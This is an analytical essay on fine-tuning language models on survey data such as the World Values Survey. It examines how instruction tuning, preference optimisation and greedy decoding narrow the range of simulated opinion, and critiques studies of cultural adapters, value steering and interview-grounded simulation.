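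Ziaei suggests that preference training, which helps turn a text predictor into a polite assistant, reinforced the socially desirable answer. This is probably a better explanation than the survey training, which used real people's answers to other questions and did not reward respectable ones. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time, though Ziaei had not trained it on surveys. Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model, gave answers to this question that varied as much as people's after the same kind of survey training.

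### What general training had already removed

The developers of Tulu 3 published a copy of the model after each stage of its general training, which started from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. This let Ziaei see at which stage the spread of opinion disappeared.

| Stage | Accuracy | Spread kept, WEIRD countries | Spread kept, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, text prediction only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
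| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After preference optimisation | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| After preference optimisation and survey training | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the loss of spread came from instruction tuning, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of requests and good replies. It cut the overall ratio from 1.22 to 0.59, opened the gap between WEIRD countries and the rest, and raised accuracy by less than a point. Survey training then raised accuracy by eight points, but it removed about an eighth of the remaining spread in WEIRD countries and a third elsewhere, where the loss was already greatest.

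The original Llama model's answers varied more than people's and had a larger average error than the survey-trained model's. Some of that variation was probably noise. But its answers were as close to the human response distributions as the survey-trained model's, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 compared with 0.55.

Qwen 3.5 9B didn't follow this pattern. Before survey training, its ratio was 0.73 and differed by at most 0.08 between WEIRD and other countries. Ordinary fine-tuning on the survey raised its accuracy from 38.4% to 52.9%, lowered the ratio only to 0.68, and left no gap between the two groups. Ziaei calls this model "unaligned", but it had already been through instruction tuning. The flattening of Nigeria's range of opinion in the Tulu models is therefore not an unavoidable result of general training or survey training.

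The headline ratio of 0.50 is based on only six questions, and its 95% interval runs from 0.39 to 0.62. Two of the six are also used in the indices behind the descriptions, although leaving them out lowers the ratio to 0.43. Ziaei wrote every prompt in English, which most Nigerians and Ethiopians in the WVS did not grow up speaking at home. Prompting the model in local languages might recover some of the variety of opinion.

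Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, give some reason to doubt this. They asked GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various acts were, using the languages that interviewers had used in each country. Its answers differed between languages, but the gap between WEIRD countries and the others was still smaller than among people. It condemned offences such as tax evasion and fare-dodging almost uniformly, and far more strictly than people do. The study used an older model and compared countries, so it doesn't settle what would happen to disagreement among Nigerians.

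### Does the training penalty favour one answer?

Ziaei partly explains the collapse by claiming, mistakenly, that cross-entropy, the usual training penalty for a wrong prediction, pushes a model towards the average answer of everyone who fits a description. Averages vary less than individuals do, so such a push would narrow the range of answers.

The model with the lowest average cross-entropy penalty reproduces the disagreement in full, giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. The average penalty is $L = -\sum_k f_k \ln p_k$, where $f_k$ is the share of people who gave answer $k$ and $p_k$ is the model's probability for it. Raising $p_k$ by a tiny amount lowers the penalty at the rate $f_k/p_k$, but probabilities must add up to 1, so another one has to fall. At the minimum no such swap helps, so $f_k/p_k$ is the same for every answer. Since the shares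 and the probabilities both add up to 1, that common ratio is 1, and $p_k = f_k$. In the example with 1s and 4s, the average penalty is 0.67 for a model that gives the two answers 60% and 40%, and 1.85 for one that puts 99% on the majority answer.

The average is the best prediction under a different penalty, squared error:

$$\sum_k f_k (k-m)^2 \quad\text{is smallest when}\quad m = \sum_k f_k\, k.$$

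Here $m$ is 2.2, an answer that nobody gave. But developers don't normally train language models this way. The training program treats "1" and "4" as two different words, with no number halfway between them.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, put the point to a direct test. They measured how often two independent answers agree, which is $C = \sum_k p_k^2$. Among the people in the example this is 0.52. A model that always says 1 agrees with itself every time, so it agrees 1.9 times as often as people do. They also proved that

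$$|C_{\text{people}} - C_{\text{model}}| \le \sqrt{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the amount by which the model's average penalty exceeds the lowest possible one. If the excess is 0.01, the two rates of agreement can differ by at most 0.1. A model can't come close to the minimum penalty and still badly misjudge how divided people are.

They then fine-tuned four small models on answers to the WVS and two American surveys. Before training, each of three models gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did, and the gap was largest on the WVS. Once the training set had more than about 3,000 answers, the median ratio of model to human agreement was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Training on less data could widen the gap. On the General Social Survey, the fourth model's ratio started at almost exactly 1, rose to 2.2 after training on a small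 set, and fell again with more data.

These models had at most 4 billion parameters and had seen the test questions in training, although the result also held for respondents whose answers they had not seen. New questions appear to be harder. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compares predictions with real answers to 22 candidate survey questions. Models fine-tuned on an earlier wave of the survey could rank the questions by how much people disagreed on them, but underestimated the disagreement. Training with cross-entropy therefore doesn't have to narrow the range of opinion, but its guarantee applies only where the model has learned what share of people give each answer.

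### Choices that do favour one answer

The method researchers use to read out a model's answer can remove the spread by itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable answer, so a model that had learned the 60/40 group's split perfectly would still output 1 every time. Ziaei's main results all come from greedy decoding.

Ziaei also drew answers at random, using temperature, a setting that controls how often less probable answers appear. A temperature of 0 is greedy decoding, and at 1 the program follows the model's own probabilities. Going from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tulu model's answers and moved its ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The model's probabilities had therefore collapsed, since it must have put about 96% on a single answer, on average, although that answer was right only 58% of the time. For a Qwen model trained the same way, 7.1% of answers changed and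 the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Ziaei didn't repeat this test on the model trained with plain cross-entropy, so greedy decoding may account for some or all of the spread missing from that model's answers.

Both models in the temperature test had learned from direct preference optimisation. In each training pair, the better answer was the respondent's own and the worse one was a different answer from someone else. With only two possible answers, 60% of the pairs in the example favour 1 over 4. The general solution that Skobelev and colleagues give for this type of training then leads to

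$$\frac{p_1}{p_4} = \frac{p_1^{\text{start}}}{p_4^{\text{start}}}\left(\frac{f_1}{f_4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Ziaei used 0.05, so the exponent is 20. The majority of 1.5 to 1 becomes odds of about 3,300 to 1, and a model that started out undecided would end up with 99.97% on the majority answer. With $\beta = 1$ it would have ended at exactly 60% and 40%.

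Real training stops well short of this limit, and Ziaei's test questions were new to the models. Skobelev and colleagues point out that the outcome depends on the starting model and on what the training rewards, so preference optimisation does not necessarily narrow the answers. But with these pairs and this setting it should narrow them, and more data would bring the model closer to the extreme instead of correcting it.

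Rewarding common answers has the same effect. Ziaei tried reinforcement learning in which the reward for an answer was the share of respondents in that country who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. In the example, answering 1 earns 1 point and answering 4 earns 0.67. Answering in the true proportions earns 0.87 on average, while always answering 1 earns the full point. With this reward, Qwen's accuracy rose to 47.5% and its ratio fell to 0.21. A reward for exact matches also favours the majority answer in principle, but it changed almost nothing in Ziaei's experiment.

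Instruction tuning narrowed the range of opinion in the Tulu models more than any other training stage, although it normally uses cross-entropy. Cross-entropy only makes a model match the examples it receives, and examples of good assistant replies are not a sample of Nigerians' opinions. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which the stage that removes the most variety differs between model families.

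### Realistic spread from the wrong source

The American ratio of roughly 1 on divisive questions looks like a success. Whether it is one depends on where the spread comes from. The total variance of people's answers $Y$ has two parts,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y \mid X]) + \mathrm{E}[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid X)],$$

where $X$ is the description in the prompt. The first part is the variance between the average answers for different descriptions, and the second is disagreement among people who fit the same one.

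Ziaei estimated from the microdata that a model that correctly learned only how answers vary with the descriptions in the prompt would keep 0.31 of the human spread on average and 0.41 in the United States. Squaring these figures gives the share of variance that the descriptions explain, about a tenth overall and a sixth among Americans. The rest is disagreement among people with the same description.

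The survey-trained Tulu model gives nearly the same answer to a given description each time, so almost all of its spread must come from differences between descriptions. For Americans it kept 0.73, well above 0.41. The total variety looks about right, but the model must be exaggerating how much a person's religion or respect for authority reveals about their opinions, while missing most of the disagreement among people who are alike in those respects.

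The model kept even less of the range of opinion than correct averages would have for Nigeria (0.11 against 0.31), Ethiopia (0.16 against 0.38) and Kenya (0.25 against 0.33). Ziaei acknowledges that the argument about averages can't explain this. The model's answers did not reflect differences that the descriptions contained.

### Six more models

*Aligned but Flattened* reports a similar loss after plain cross-entropy training, which doesn't fit easily with the account given so far. The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 24,324 examples from 20 respondents in each of 14 countries. They then had the models answer 31 questions in the role of 80 respondents from each country.

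| | People | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between people from different countries, out of 100 | 37.9 | 17.5 to 31.2 | 3.9 to 10.0 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 50.0% | 38.5% to 41.6% | 47.6% to 57.7% |
| Different options chosen per question | 3.61 | 2.06 to 2.66 | 1.06 to 1.65 |

After training, all six models gave answers more similar to the human ones. But some of the models used barely more than one option per question, so they gave nearly everyone the same reply. On trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", while almost all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers interpret this as the models defaulting to a cautious option close to most people's answers. However, "trust somewhat" would have been closer on average, so the result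 looks more like an error.

The most likely reason for the conflict with Skobelev and colleagues is that the researchers used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable answer, while Skobelev and colleagues looked at the probabilities. The amount of data can't explain the conflict, as 24,324 examples is far more than 3,000. Under greedy decoding, even a model that had learned every response distribution perfectly could appear to have lost the range of opinion. Reading the probabilities out of the six trained models could easily settle this.

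The measure of diversity compares individuals from different countries, so it counts ordinary disagreement between people as cultural difference. If two countries both split 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, two random people, one from each, would differ 48% of the time even though the countries have the same distribution of answers. A perfect model with greedy decoding would give the majority answer for both countries and score 0, which correctly shows no difference between the countries but misses the disagreement among their people.

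The researchers suspect that training concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. They compared the most active internal units before and after training, and usually found that fewer than 10% of the original group were still among the most active. They don't claim that this causes the flattening. Training that preserved every difference of opinion could just as well change which units are most active.

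The researchers also warn about minorities, and single out the Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst. Training lowered one model's similarity score for this group from 51.5 to 37.6, but raised the score in three of the six models. The score fell in all six only when the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western answers were crowding out Nigerian ones.

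### Ways to keep the disagreement

The easiest remedy is to report a model's probabilities, or draw answers from them, instead of taking the top answer. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so training has to preserve them. One option is to train on response distributions, as Suh and colleagues did with American polls. Another is to train on individual answers with plain cross-entropy, which ideally gives the same result. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes an example by Kolluri and colleagues, who used 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in social science experiments. According to Ziaei, the best of Kolluri's models matched people's response distributions 26% better than its untrained version on studies that were not in its training data.

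Ziaei tried to repair the collapsed Tulu model by replacing a random 5% of its answers with answers from the untrained Qwen model. The overall ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the ratio for Nigeria from 0.13 to 0.36, while accuracy fell by 1.3 points. The distance from the human distributions shrank only slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51.

This remedy also shows how easy it is to game the ratio. Suppose a model answers 1 to the wife-beating question for every Nigerian, and a second model replaces one in twenty of those answers with a 10. The standard deviation becomes $9\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95} = 1.96$, close to the real figure of 1.99. The ratio would be nearly perfect, but the answers would badly misrepresent Nigerian opinion. Developers should therefore check the whole distribution as well.

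Another approach is to ask the model for a distribution. Ziaei had GPT-4o state the probability of each answer, then drew one answer per respondent. On wife-beating, the ratio rose from 0 to 1.02. But the average over all questions rose from 0.61 to 1.34, and the ratio on the importance of family reached 2.02, so the sampled answers now showed much more disagreement than there really was. Accuracy fell by 12 points. Some of that fall comes from sampling itself, since even perfect sampling is less accurate than always giving the majority answer (52% against 60% in the example). Simply telling GPT-4o to answer as a randomly chosen member of the population had little effect.

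All of these methods leave the model unable to tell who holds which opinion. Better information about each person addresses this directly. If an interview reveals which 40% of the group would answer 4, a model can give each person a single answer and be fully accurate while still reproducing the group's full range of answers.

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each of them for about two hours, starting with their life story and asking follow-up questions. The participants also filled in surveys and played games for real money. The current version of the study used Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to the General Social Survey, with any question it was predicting removed from the prompt.

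| What the prediction was based on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Demographics, with a model fine-tuned on other participants | 62.2% |
| Interview and survey answers, with the same fine-tuning | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

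Giving the model a person's demographics raised accuracy by about one point over giving it no information about the person. With interviews and survey answers, accuracy rose by 12 points, and the spread of answers rose from 0.70 to 0.87 of the human figure. The model also exaggerated the link between people's attitudes and their ideology less. Across eight such distortions, fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the same interviews and survey answers closed a median of 69% of the gap between the demographics-based simulation and real people, compared with 28% when it was fine-tuned on demographics alone.

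Researchers often quote a figure from the first version of the study, that the simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% by the same calculation in the current version.

Results were weaker for the games, where neither interviews nor surveys improved predictions of how people would share or invest money. The fine-tuned models had the smallest errors, but Park and colleagues found that they got them by predicting nearly the same choice for everyone.

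Not everyone accepts that more detail solves the problem. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer personas don't make models faithful to individuals.

Two-hour interviews are expensive (Park and colleagues paid participants $60, which also covered the first round of surveys and experiments), and nobody has them for the WVS samples. But much less information may be enough. When the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and survey answers alone did as well as full interviews. The WVS questionnaire already has 259 questions on people's views, so a developer could give a model most of a respondent's answers and have it predict the rest. All of the participants were English-speaking Americans, so it is untested whether this works as well in Nigeria as in the United States.

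It also helps only with people who have already answered a questionnaire. The woman with the job offer can't supply her father's answers. A model's estimate that seven in ten people would accept her plan, with older men more evenly split, is more useful to her than a single guess at what he would say.

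## Whether survey training carries over to tasks outside the survey

The fifth premise of the argument for survey training is that what a model learns carries over to situations the questionnaire doesn't cover. The woman with the job offer wants advice about a conversation, not a guess at how her father would fill in a questionnaire. Survey training helps her only if the model can use other people's answers to give that advice. Experiments suggest that training on survey-style answers can change how a model behaves in other tasks, but there is much less evidence that the change brings the model closer to the culture whose answers it learned.

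### Detecting offensive text

CultureLLM, which Cheng Li and colleagues published in 2024, was one of the first popular methods for training models on the World Values Survey (WVS). It treats a culture's average answer to each survey question as the correct one. Typical questions ask whether one of the respondent's main goals in life has been to make their parents proud, or whether children suffer when their mother works for pay. A program then rewords the questions to produce more examples. The rewordings give the model practice at recognising a question but add no information about what people think, so they repeat any error in the average answer.

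Li and colleagues tested their models on detecting offensive text in several languages. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) re-examined the approach for ten cultures, which they defined mostly by language. For example, Iraq and Jordan represented Arabic culture, and Argentina and Mexico represented Spanish. They trained a separate adapter for each culture, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's output without changing its original weights. The training examples paired questions with answers but named no country, so each adapter learned to give its culture's answers by default.

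The models then classified 68,607 texts, many of them social media posts, as offensive or not, hateful or not, and so on. The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really are offensive, with recall $R$, the share of offensive texts that the model flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

On a scale from 0 to 100, labeling texts by coin flip would score 50 if half the texts were offensive and about 29 if one in five were.

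Survey training raised the average score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had only learned to predict text, from 23.77 to 27.21. It lowered the instruction-tuned version's average from 30.00 to 27.98. The averages for the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell by about a point or less.

These falls are too small to show that training did harm. When the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Llama three times from different random starting points, its score averaged 29.61 with a standard deviation of 1.91. More than half of its fall in the first comparison came from Spanish, where the score dropped from 39.14 to 25.85. But only the base model, which few people would use as a chatbot, showed any sign of the improvement that the fifth premise predicts.

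### Fewer unusable answers

Even the base model's gain may have little to do with culture. Before training, a fifth of its answers were unusable, often because it repeated the post or the question instead of choosing an option. Survey training shows a model thousands of questions, each followed by a short answer from a fixed list, so it teaches the model to reply in that form. After training, all four models gave fewer unusable answers.

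A rough calculation can separate this effect from better judgement. If unusable answers count as wrong, a model's overall score is about equal to its score on usable answers multiplied by the share of answers that are usable. The last column below divides the overall score by that share to estimate the score on usable answers. This calculation would be exact for accuracy but is approximate for F1.

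| Model | Overall score, before and after | Usable answers, before and after | Implied score on usable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, base | 23.8 → 27.2 | 80% → 85% | 30 → 32 |
| Llama, instruction-tuned | 30.0 → 28.0 | 79% → 89% | 38 → 31 |
| Gemma | 40.4 → 39.2 | 88% → 100% | 46 → 39 |
| Qwen | 49.1 → 48.5 | 93% → 100% | 53 → 48 |

About half of the base model's gain disappears after adjusting for the additional usable answers. In the other three models, better formatting seems to have hidden a decline in the judgements themselves. Better formatting probably also helped the models in the Singapore study, but their test was another questionnaire, so the format was at least relevant.

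Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained one adapter on the answers of all ten cultures together. With this adapter, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 34.57, compared with 27.98 for the separate adapters and 30.00 without training. The simplest explanation is that the mixed adapter, which had more training data, got more practice at answering questions. If the separate adapters worked by teaching the model what Koreans or Greeks value, mixing the cultures' answers should have made the results worse.

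### Whether an adapter suits its own culture

The researchers wanted to know whether each adapter worked best on texts from its own culture. They tested every adapter on every culture's texts and summarised the results in a distinctiveness score. If $M_{ji}$ is the F1 score of culture $j$'s adapter on texts from culture $i$, the distinctiveness score for $n$ cultures is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}.$$

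Each culture's own adapter is thus compared with the best adapter for that culture. Take two invented cultures with the following F1 scores.

| | Texts from A | Texts from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 40 | 30 |
| Adapter B | 50 | 60 |

Adapter A scores 40 on culture A's texts, where the best score is 50, so it gets 0.8. Adapter B has the best score on culture B's texts, so it gets 1. The distinctiveness score is the average of the two, 0.9, even though adapter B is better than adapter A for both cultures.

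A more serious problem is that a perfect score, $D = 1$, can mean either that each adapter is a specialist or that the two adapters don't differ. If training had no effect, the adapters would be identical, so every ratio would be 1 and so would $D$.

Assigning the adapters to cultures at random gives a baseline score. In the example, using each adapter on the other culture's texts gives $(50/50 + 30/60)/2 = 0.75$. The average over both possible assignments is 0.825, so the real score of 0.9 is only slightly above the baseline.

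The instruction-tuned Llama scored 0.76 after training on the WVS. Randomly reassigned adapters would score 0.72 on average, according to a calculation from Adilazuarda and colleagues' full results table. Only the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best for their own cultures. The Spanish adapter was the best for eight of the ten cultures, including Bengali, German and Turkish. The opinions of Argentines and Mexicans seem unlikely to help a model recognise an insult in Bengali, so this adapter probably differed from the others in a more general way, such as how readily it called a text offensive.

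Qwen's high score of 0.92 on survey data alone may not mean that its adapters specialised. Training changed its average F1 score by less than a point, so the adapters may have been similar to each other. Some individual scores did move by five or six points, including a rise on Spanish and a fall on Arabic. Comparing the 0.92 with the score of shuffled adapters would show how much of it reflects specialisation.

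### Adding facts and social norms

Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers were too abstract, so they added Wikipedia articles on each culture and NormAd, a collection of short stories about etiquette in named countries. Each story comes with some background, a rule of thumb and an explanation. In one British story, Elena texts her friend Tom before visiting and then asks whether he needs her to leave by a certain time. The model has to decide whether her behaviour is socially acceptable.

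The effect on offensive text depended on the model.

| Training data | Llama, instruction-tuned | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 29.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 |
| NormAd | 38.4 | 37.1 | 48.3 |
| WVS and NormAd | 40.9 | 40.0 | 47.7 |
| WVS, NormAd and Wikipedia | 38.2 | 37.9 | 44.1 |

Only Llama clearly benefited from the norms in NormAd, and it got most of that benefit without any survey data. Adding NormAd to the survey data left the two better models within a point of their survey-only scores, and adding Wikipedia as well made them do worse.

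The researchers put more weight on distinctiveness, which rose in all three models when they combined the WVS with NormAd. Llama's score rose from 0.76 to 0.89. In the run with a full published table, it was 0.88, while shuffled adapters would have scored 0.80. The advantage over shuffling therefore grew much less than the score did, from about 0.04 to 0.07. Most of the score's rise came from the adapters becoming more equal, and only one of the ten was now the best for its own culture.

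The added texts also didn't always describe the people who had answered the survey. The English survey answers came from the United States, the Portuguese ones from Brazil, and the Spanish ones from Argentina and Mexico, but the Wikipedia articles covered the cultures of England, Portugal and Spain. The NormAd data ranged from 27 examples for Korean to 239 for Arabic. The results are therefore a weak test of whether detailed, well-matched descriptions of social norms would help.

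Adilazuarda and colleagues also checked whether survey training interfered with a model's factual knowledge, using MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as mathematics and biology. The base Llama scored 35.05. After training, its score ranged from 19.74 with the Turkish adapter to 48.67 with the Bengali one. The model can't have learned subjects like biology from Bangladeshi survey answers, so the adapters probably changed how it handled exam questions rather than what it knew.

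The instruction-tuned Llama's average fell from 45.38 to 42.78, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. Training on NormAd alone lowered that average to 19.63 and Gemma's to 8.07, but 72% to 83% of their exam answers were then unusable. Adding the survey data back eliminated the unusable answers and raised the scores to 50.43 and 55.19. The survey questions seem to have helped here mainly because they look like exam questions.

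### What an offensiveness label measures

The test makes some sense, because someone who understands a culture should be better at recognising what offends its members. A joke about a person's mother, for example, may be harmless in one place and deeply offensive in another. But a model can recognise many offensive posts, such as those containing common slurs or threats, just by knowing the language, regardless of what it has learned about the speaker's views on subjects like divorce.

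Some of the test data has even less to do with values. The Arabic, Chinese and Turkish tests include spam detection, which accounts for 1,000 of the 3,712 Chinese texts. Half of the datasets listed for Korean appear to contain English posts from Twitter and Reddit. The list has no datasets for Greek, although the paper reports Greek scores. A good or poor result on such a test isn't strong evidence of whether a model learned about a culture.

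The tests also use different texts for each culture. A model that is better at Turkish than Greek will get different scores in the two languages even if it can't predict how Turks and Greeks differ in what they find offensive. A better test would have people in several countries rate translations of the same texts, and keep only the texts whose ratings differ between countries. General skill at detecting insults wouldn't be enough, because the model would have to predict who objects to which text.

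### Changing a model's moral judgements

The most favourable evidence for the fifth premise comes from an experiment by Nie and colleagues. They trained models to give the lowest rating to statements expressing one of Schwartz's ten values, then had the models judge quarrels described on Reddit. They also used a control that Adilazuarda and colleagues' comparison lacked, training another copy of each model on the same prompts but leaving its original ratings unchanged. Both copies were trained to give short numerical answers, so training on the format can't explain a difference between them.

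GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the verdicts that people who care more or less about that value would favour. Two people checked 290 of these labels and rated their reasonableness, on average, at 4.10 out of 5 for the value and 4.38 for the verdicts. Each model's score measures how much probability it moved towards the expected verdict. A gain for that verdict counts in full, a gain for the opposite verdict is subtracted, and a gain for the remaining verdict counts half. A model that moves 10 percentage points from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore scores 20.

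Falcon3 7B averaged 5.1, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.6 and Qwen3 8B averaged 18.5 across the seven values that came up often enough in the posts. Two other methods based on the same statements had little effect. Direct preference optimisation scored at most 1.1, and steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers, scored at most 1.2.

The results behind this average varied widely between values. Lowering the rating of security moved Qwen3's judgements by 60.7, more than any other change in any model. Lowering the rating of conformity moved all three models' judgements slightly in the wrong direction, even though the ratings themselves had fallen as intended. Statements about doing something carried over better than statements about restraint, deference or keeping things as they are. That is a drawback for modelling the woman's father, since deference to the neighbours may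 be much of what holds him back.

Part of the measured shift could come from models becoming less decisive. Suppose a model gives 60% probability to the verdict that fits a strong commitment to the value, 30% to the opposite verdict and 10% to the third. If training makes it give each verdict the same probability, it scores about 42, even though it has only become less decisive. The control copy doesn't rule this out, because forcing one value's ratings to the bottom of the scale may make a model less decisive than leaving them alone would. Reporting the change in each verdict separately would show whether this happened.

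Nie and colleagues also tested some of the models on MACHIAVELLI, a text game in which the player makes social decisions by choosing among actions. Lowering achievement, which relates directly to the game's rewards, had the clearest effect. Lowering power, which is less directly related to them, gave mixed results. The researchers treat the game as a secondary test, but it extends the finding from judging a story to making a series of choices.

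### Changing behaviour and getting a culture right

These shifts don't show that a model represents the views of any group of people more accurately, since no participants from a particular country judged the Reddit posts. The researchers tested whether the model's judgements moved in the expected direction, which is a reasonable aim for a study of how to steer a model.

A developer who wants a model to represent a country also needs the change to be the right size. Suppose that 65% of people in country A would side with someone who refuses a friend a large loan, and that a model estimates 50% before survey training and 80% after it. The model has gone from underestimating the share by 15 points to overestimating it by 15 points. The training would look very successful if we measured only how far the model moved in the right direction, even though its estimate is no more accurate.

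Real differences between countries are also smaller than those in the experiment. The researchers lowered every rating of a value to 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, whereas the average ratings in two countries might differ by half a point. It is unclear whether such a small difference in training would produce a noticeable shift, and whether any shift would be larger for the values on which the countries differ.

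For survey training to make a model accurate in this way, people's questionnaire answers would also have to show how they weigh the same values in a concrete situation. Otherwise, a model that applied the answers perfectly would still get the situation wrong.

### Re3Culture

Yao and colleagues tested this condition with people. Their dataset, Re3Culture, covers more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, including at least 150 from each community. Participants had to show a lasting connection to their community, for instance through nationality, years of residence and main language. The researchers also tried to include people of different ages, sexes, regions and ethnic groups.

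Every participant filled in the 21-item short version of Schwartz's questionnaire and a 24-item version of Hofstede's. They also wrote principles for how people should behave in areas such as family or work, and answered questions about concrete situations taken from real chatbot conversations and existing collections of questions. Participants used only situations they considered important to their culture, distinctive of it and plausible in real life, rating each at least 4 out of 5 on all three. For each one, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote a response based on that ranking, and listed inappropriate responses.

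Participants did all of this from two perspectives, first describing what they thought their community values and expects, including things they personally disagreed with, and then separately describing their own view. Across the four communities, the researchers collected more than 1,400 completed questionnaires, 20,000 principles and responses to 6,000 situated questions.

The researchers compared the questionnaire with the situations using pairs of values that a participant treated as relevant to a situation but did not rank equally. For example, if a man rates security above self-direction in the questionnaire, but selects both values and puts self-direction first when asked whether a daughter should move away for work, the questionnaire has predicted the order incorrectly.

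Over all such pairs, participants' questionnaires predicted the order correctly about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A participant's own questionnaire did better than those of people with very different values, so it contained some relevant information, but very little for deciding which value comes first.

Participants' ranking of values depended heavily on the topic. When the researchers converted the rankings into shares of emphasis, conformity received 0.201 and self-direction 0.153 in questions about law, rights and social justice. In questions about personal life choices, conformity received 0.115 and self-direction 0.361. A model that learned a single order of values for a country would be wrong on one of these topics, even if that order was correct on average.

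### How much the 53% can show

The link may be weak partly because of how the researchers measured it. Participants described their values in many different terms, and GPT-5.4 assigned each term to one of Schwartz's ten values, which often required judgement. For example, "caring for one's parents" could reasonably count as benevolence, tradition or conformity.

Errors of this kind push the result towards 50%. If the recorded order of a pair is correct with probability $c$, and the questionnaire truly predicts the order with accuracy $a$, the observed accuracy is

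$$ca + (1-c)(1-a) = 0.5 + (2c-1)(a-0.5).$$

Measurement error could make the link look weaker than it is, but it would have to be very common to hide a strong link. If one pair in five is recorded in the wrong order, an observed accuracy of 53% corresponds to a true accuracy of 55%. True accuracy would reach 60% only if 35% of the pairs were misordered.

The test is also demanding. It compares only values that the participant had selected as relevant, and does not measure whether the questionnaire could predict that selection. Participants chose from a list prepared for each question, so the situation determined much of the answer. The short questionnaire measures most values with only two items, which makes an individual's scores unreliable. Averages for whole communities might predict better, for the same reason that general attitudes predict patterns of behaviour better than single acts.

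The participants weren't a random sample of their countries. Local companies recruited them, and all of them had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models, which probably excluded many older and poorer people. GPT-5.2 also helped select the situations. One selection step kept only questions on which models responded differently when role-playing people from different cultures, so the dataset may miss cultural differences that didn't show up in the models' responses. Because participants said what should happen rather than what they did, Re3Culture tests the step from general values to values in a situation, but not the further step to behaviour.

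### Whose answers a model should carry over

Re3Culture also shows differences within communities that a single national profile leaves out. It compared average scores on Schwartz's ten values, which are measured on a six-point scale. Demographic groups within a community differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the four communities differed from each other (0.354).

Chance accounts for part of the first figure, because small groups have less reliable averages. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, two groups of 30 people with the same values would differ by about 0.16 on average, while two groups of 175 would differ by 0.07. But a demographic group was a worse guide to its community than a random selection of participants, so the differences between groups aren't due only to chance. A model trained on a country's average profile would miss those differences.

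Participants' own values were similar, but not identical, to those they attributed to their communities. The researchers suggest that people's perceptions of their community may lag behind changes in its members' private views, or reflect its most visible norms. This fits the findings about Saudi husbands, although Re3Culture covers other countries and many more topics.

When models played members of the four communities, their answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. The models' answers also matched adults under 45 better than older adults, and varied less between demographic groups than people's answers did. A model may therefore already represent a country's values much as its people perceive them. That could help it predict what neighbours will say about a daughter who leaves home. Training on survey answers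 about private opinions could remove this advantage, unless the developer keeps personal and perceived values separate in the training data.

### Surveys, scenarios and simulated conversations

Developers who find survey answers too abstract can train a model on examples that look more like its eventual task. Yao and colleagues compared several sources of training data by training a separate Qwen3.5-27B adapter for each combination of source and country. They used the WVS, a collection of answers from international polls, CultureLLM's reworded survey questions, and three sources that less closely resemble questionnaires.

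| Source | What the model learns to produce | Examples for China |
|---|---|---|
| WVS | The country's most common survey answer | 222 |
| CultureLLM | Answers to reworded survey questions | 980 |
| CulturePark | Opinions from conversations between models playing people from different cultures | 686 |
| CAReDiO | Answers that a program revised to be more typical and distinctive of a culture | 2,048 |
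| CARE | Responses that people rated 8 to 10 out of 10 | 1,293 |

Simulated conversations are cheap to produce, and they contain reasons and disagreements that survey answers lack. But the speakers are models, so the conversations can only draw on what those models have already learned about a culture. If the models exaggerate how traditional Koreans are, training on their conversations will pass on the exaggeration and make it sound more natural. CulturePark has less of this problem if real survey answers constrain what the speakers say, but the conversations still don't add evidence about people.

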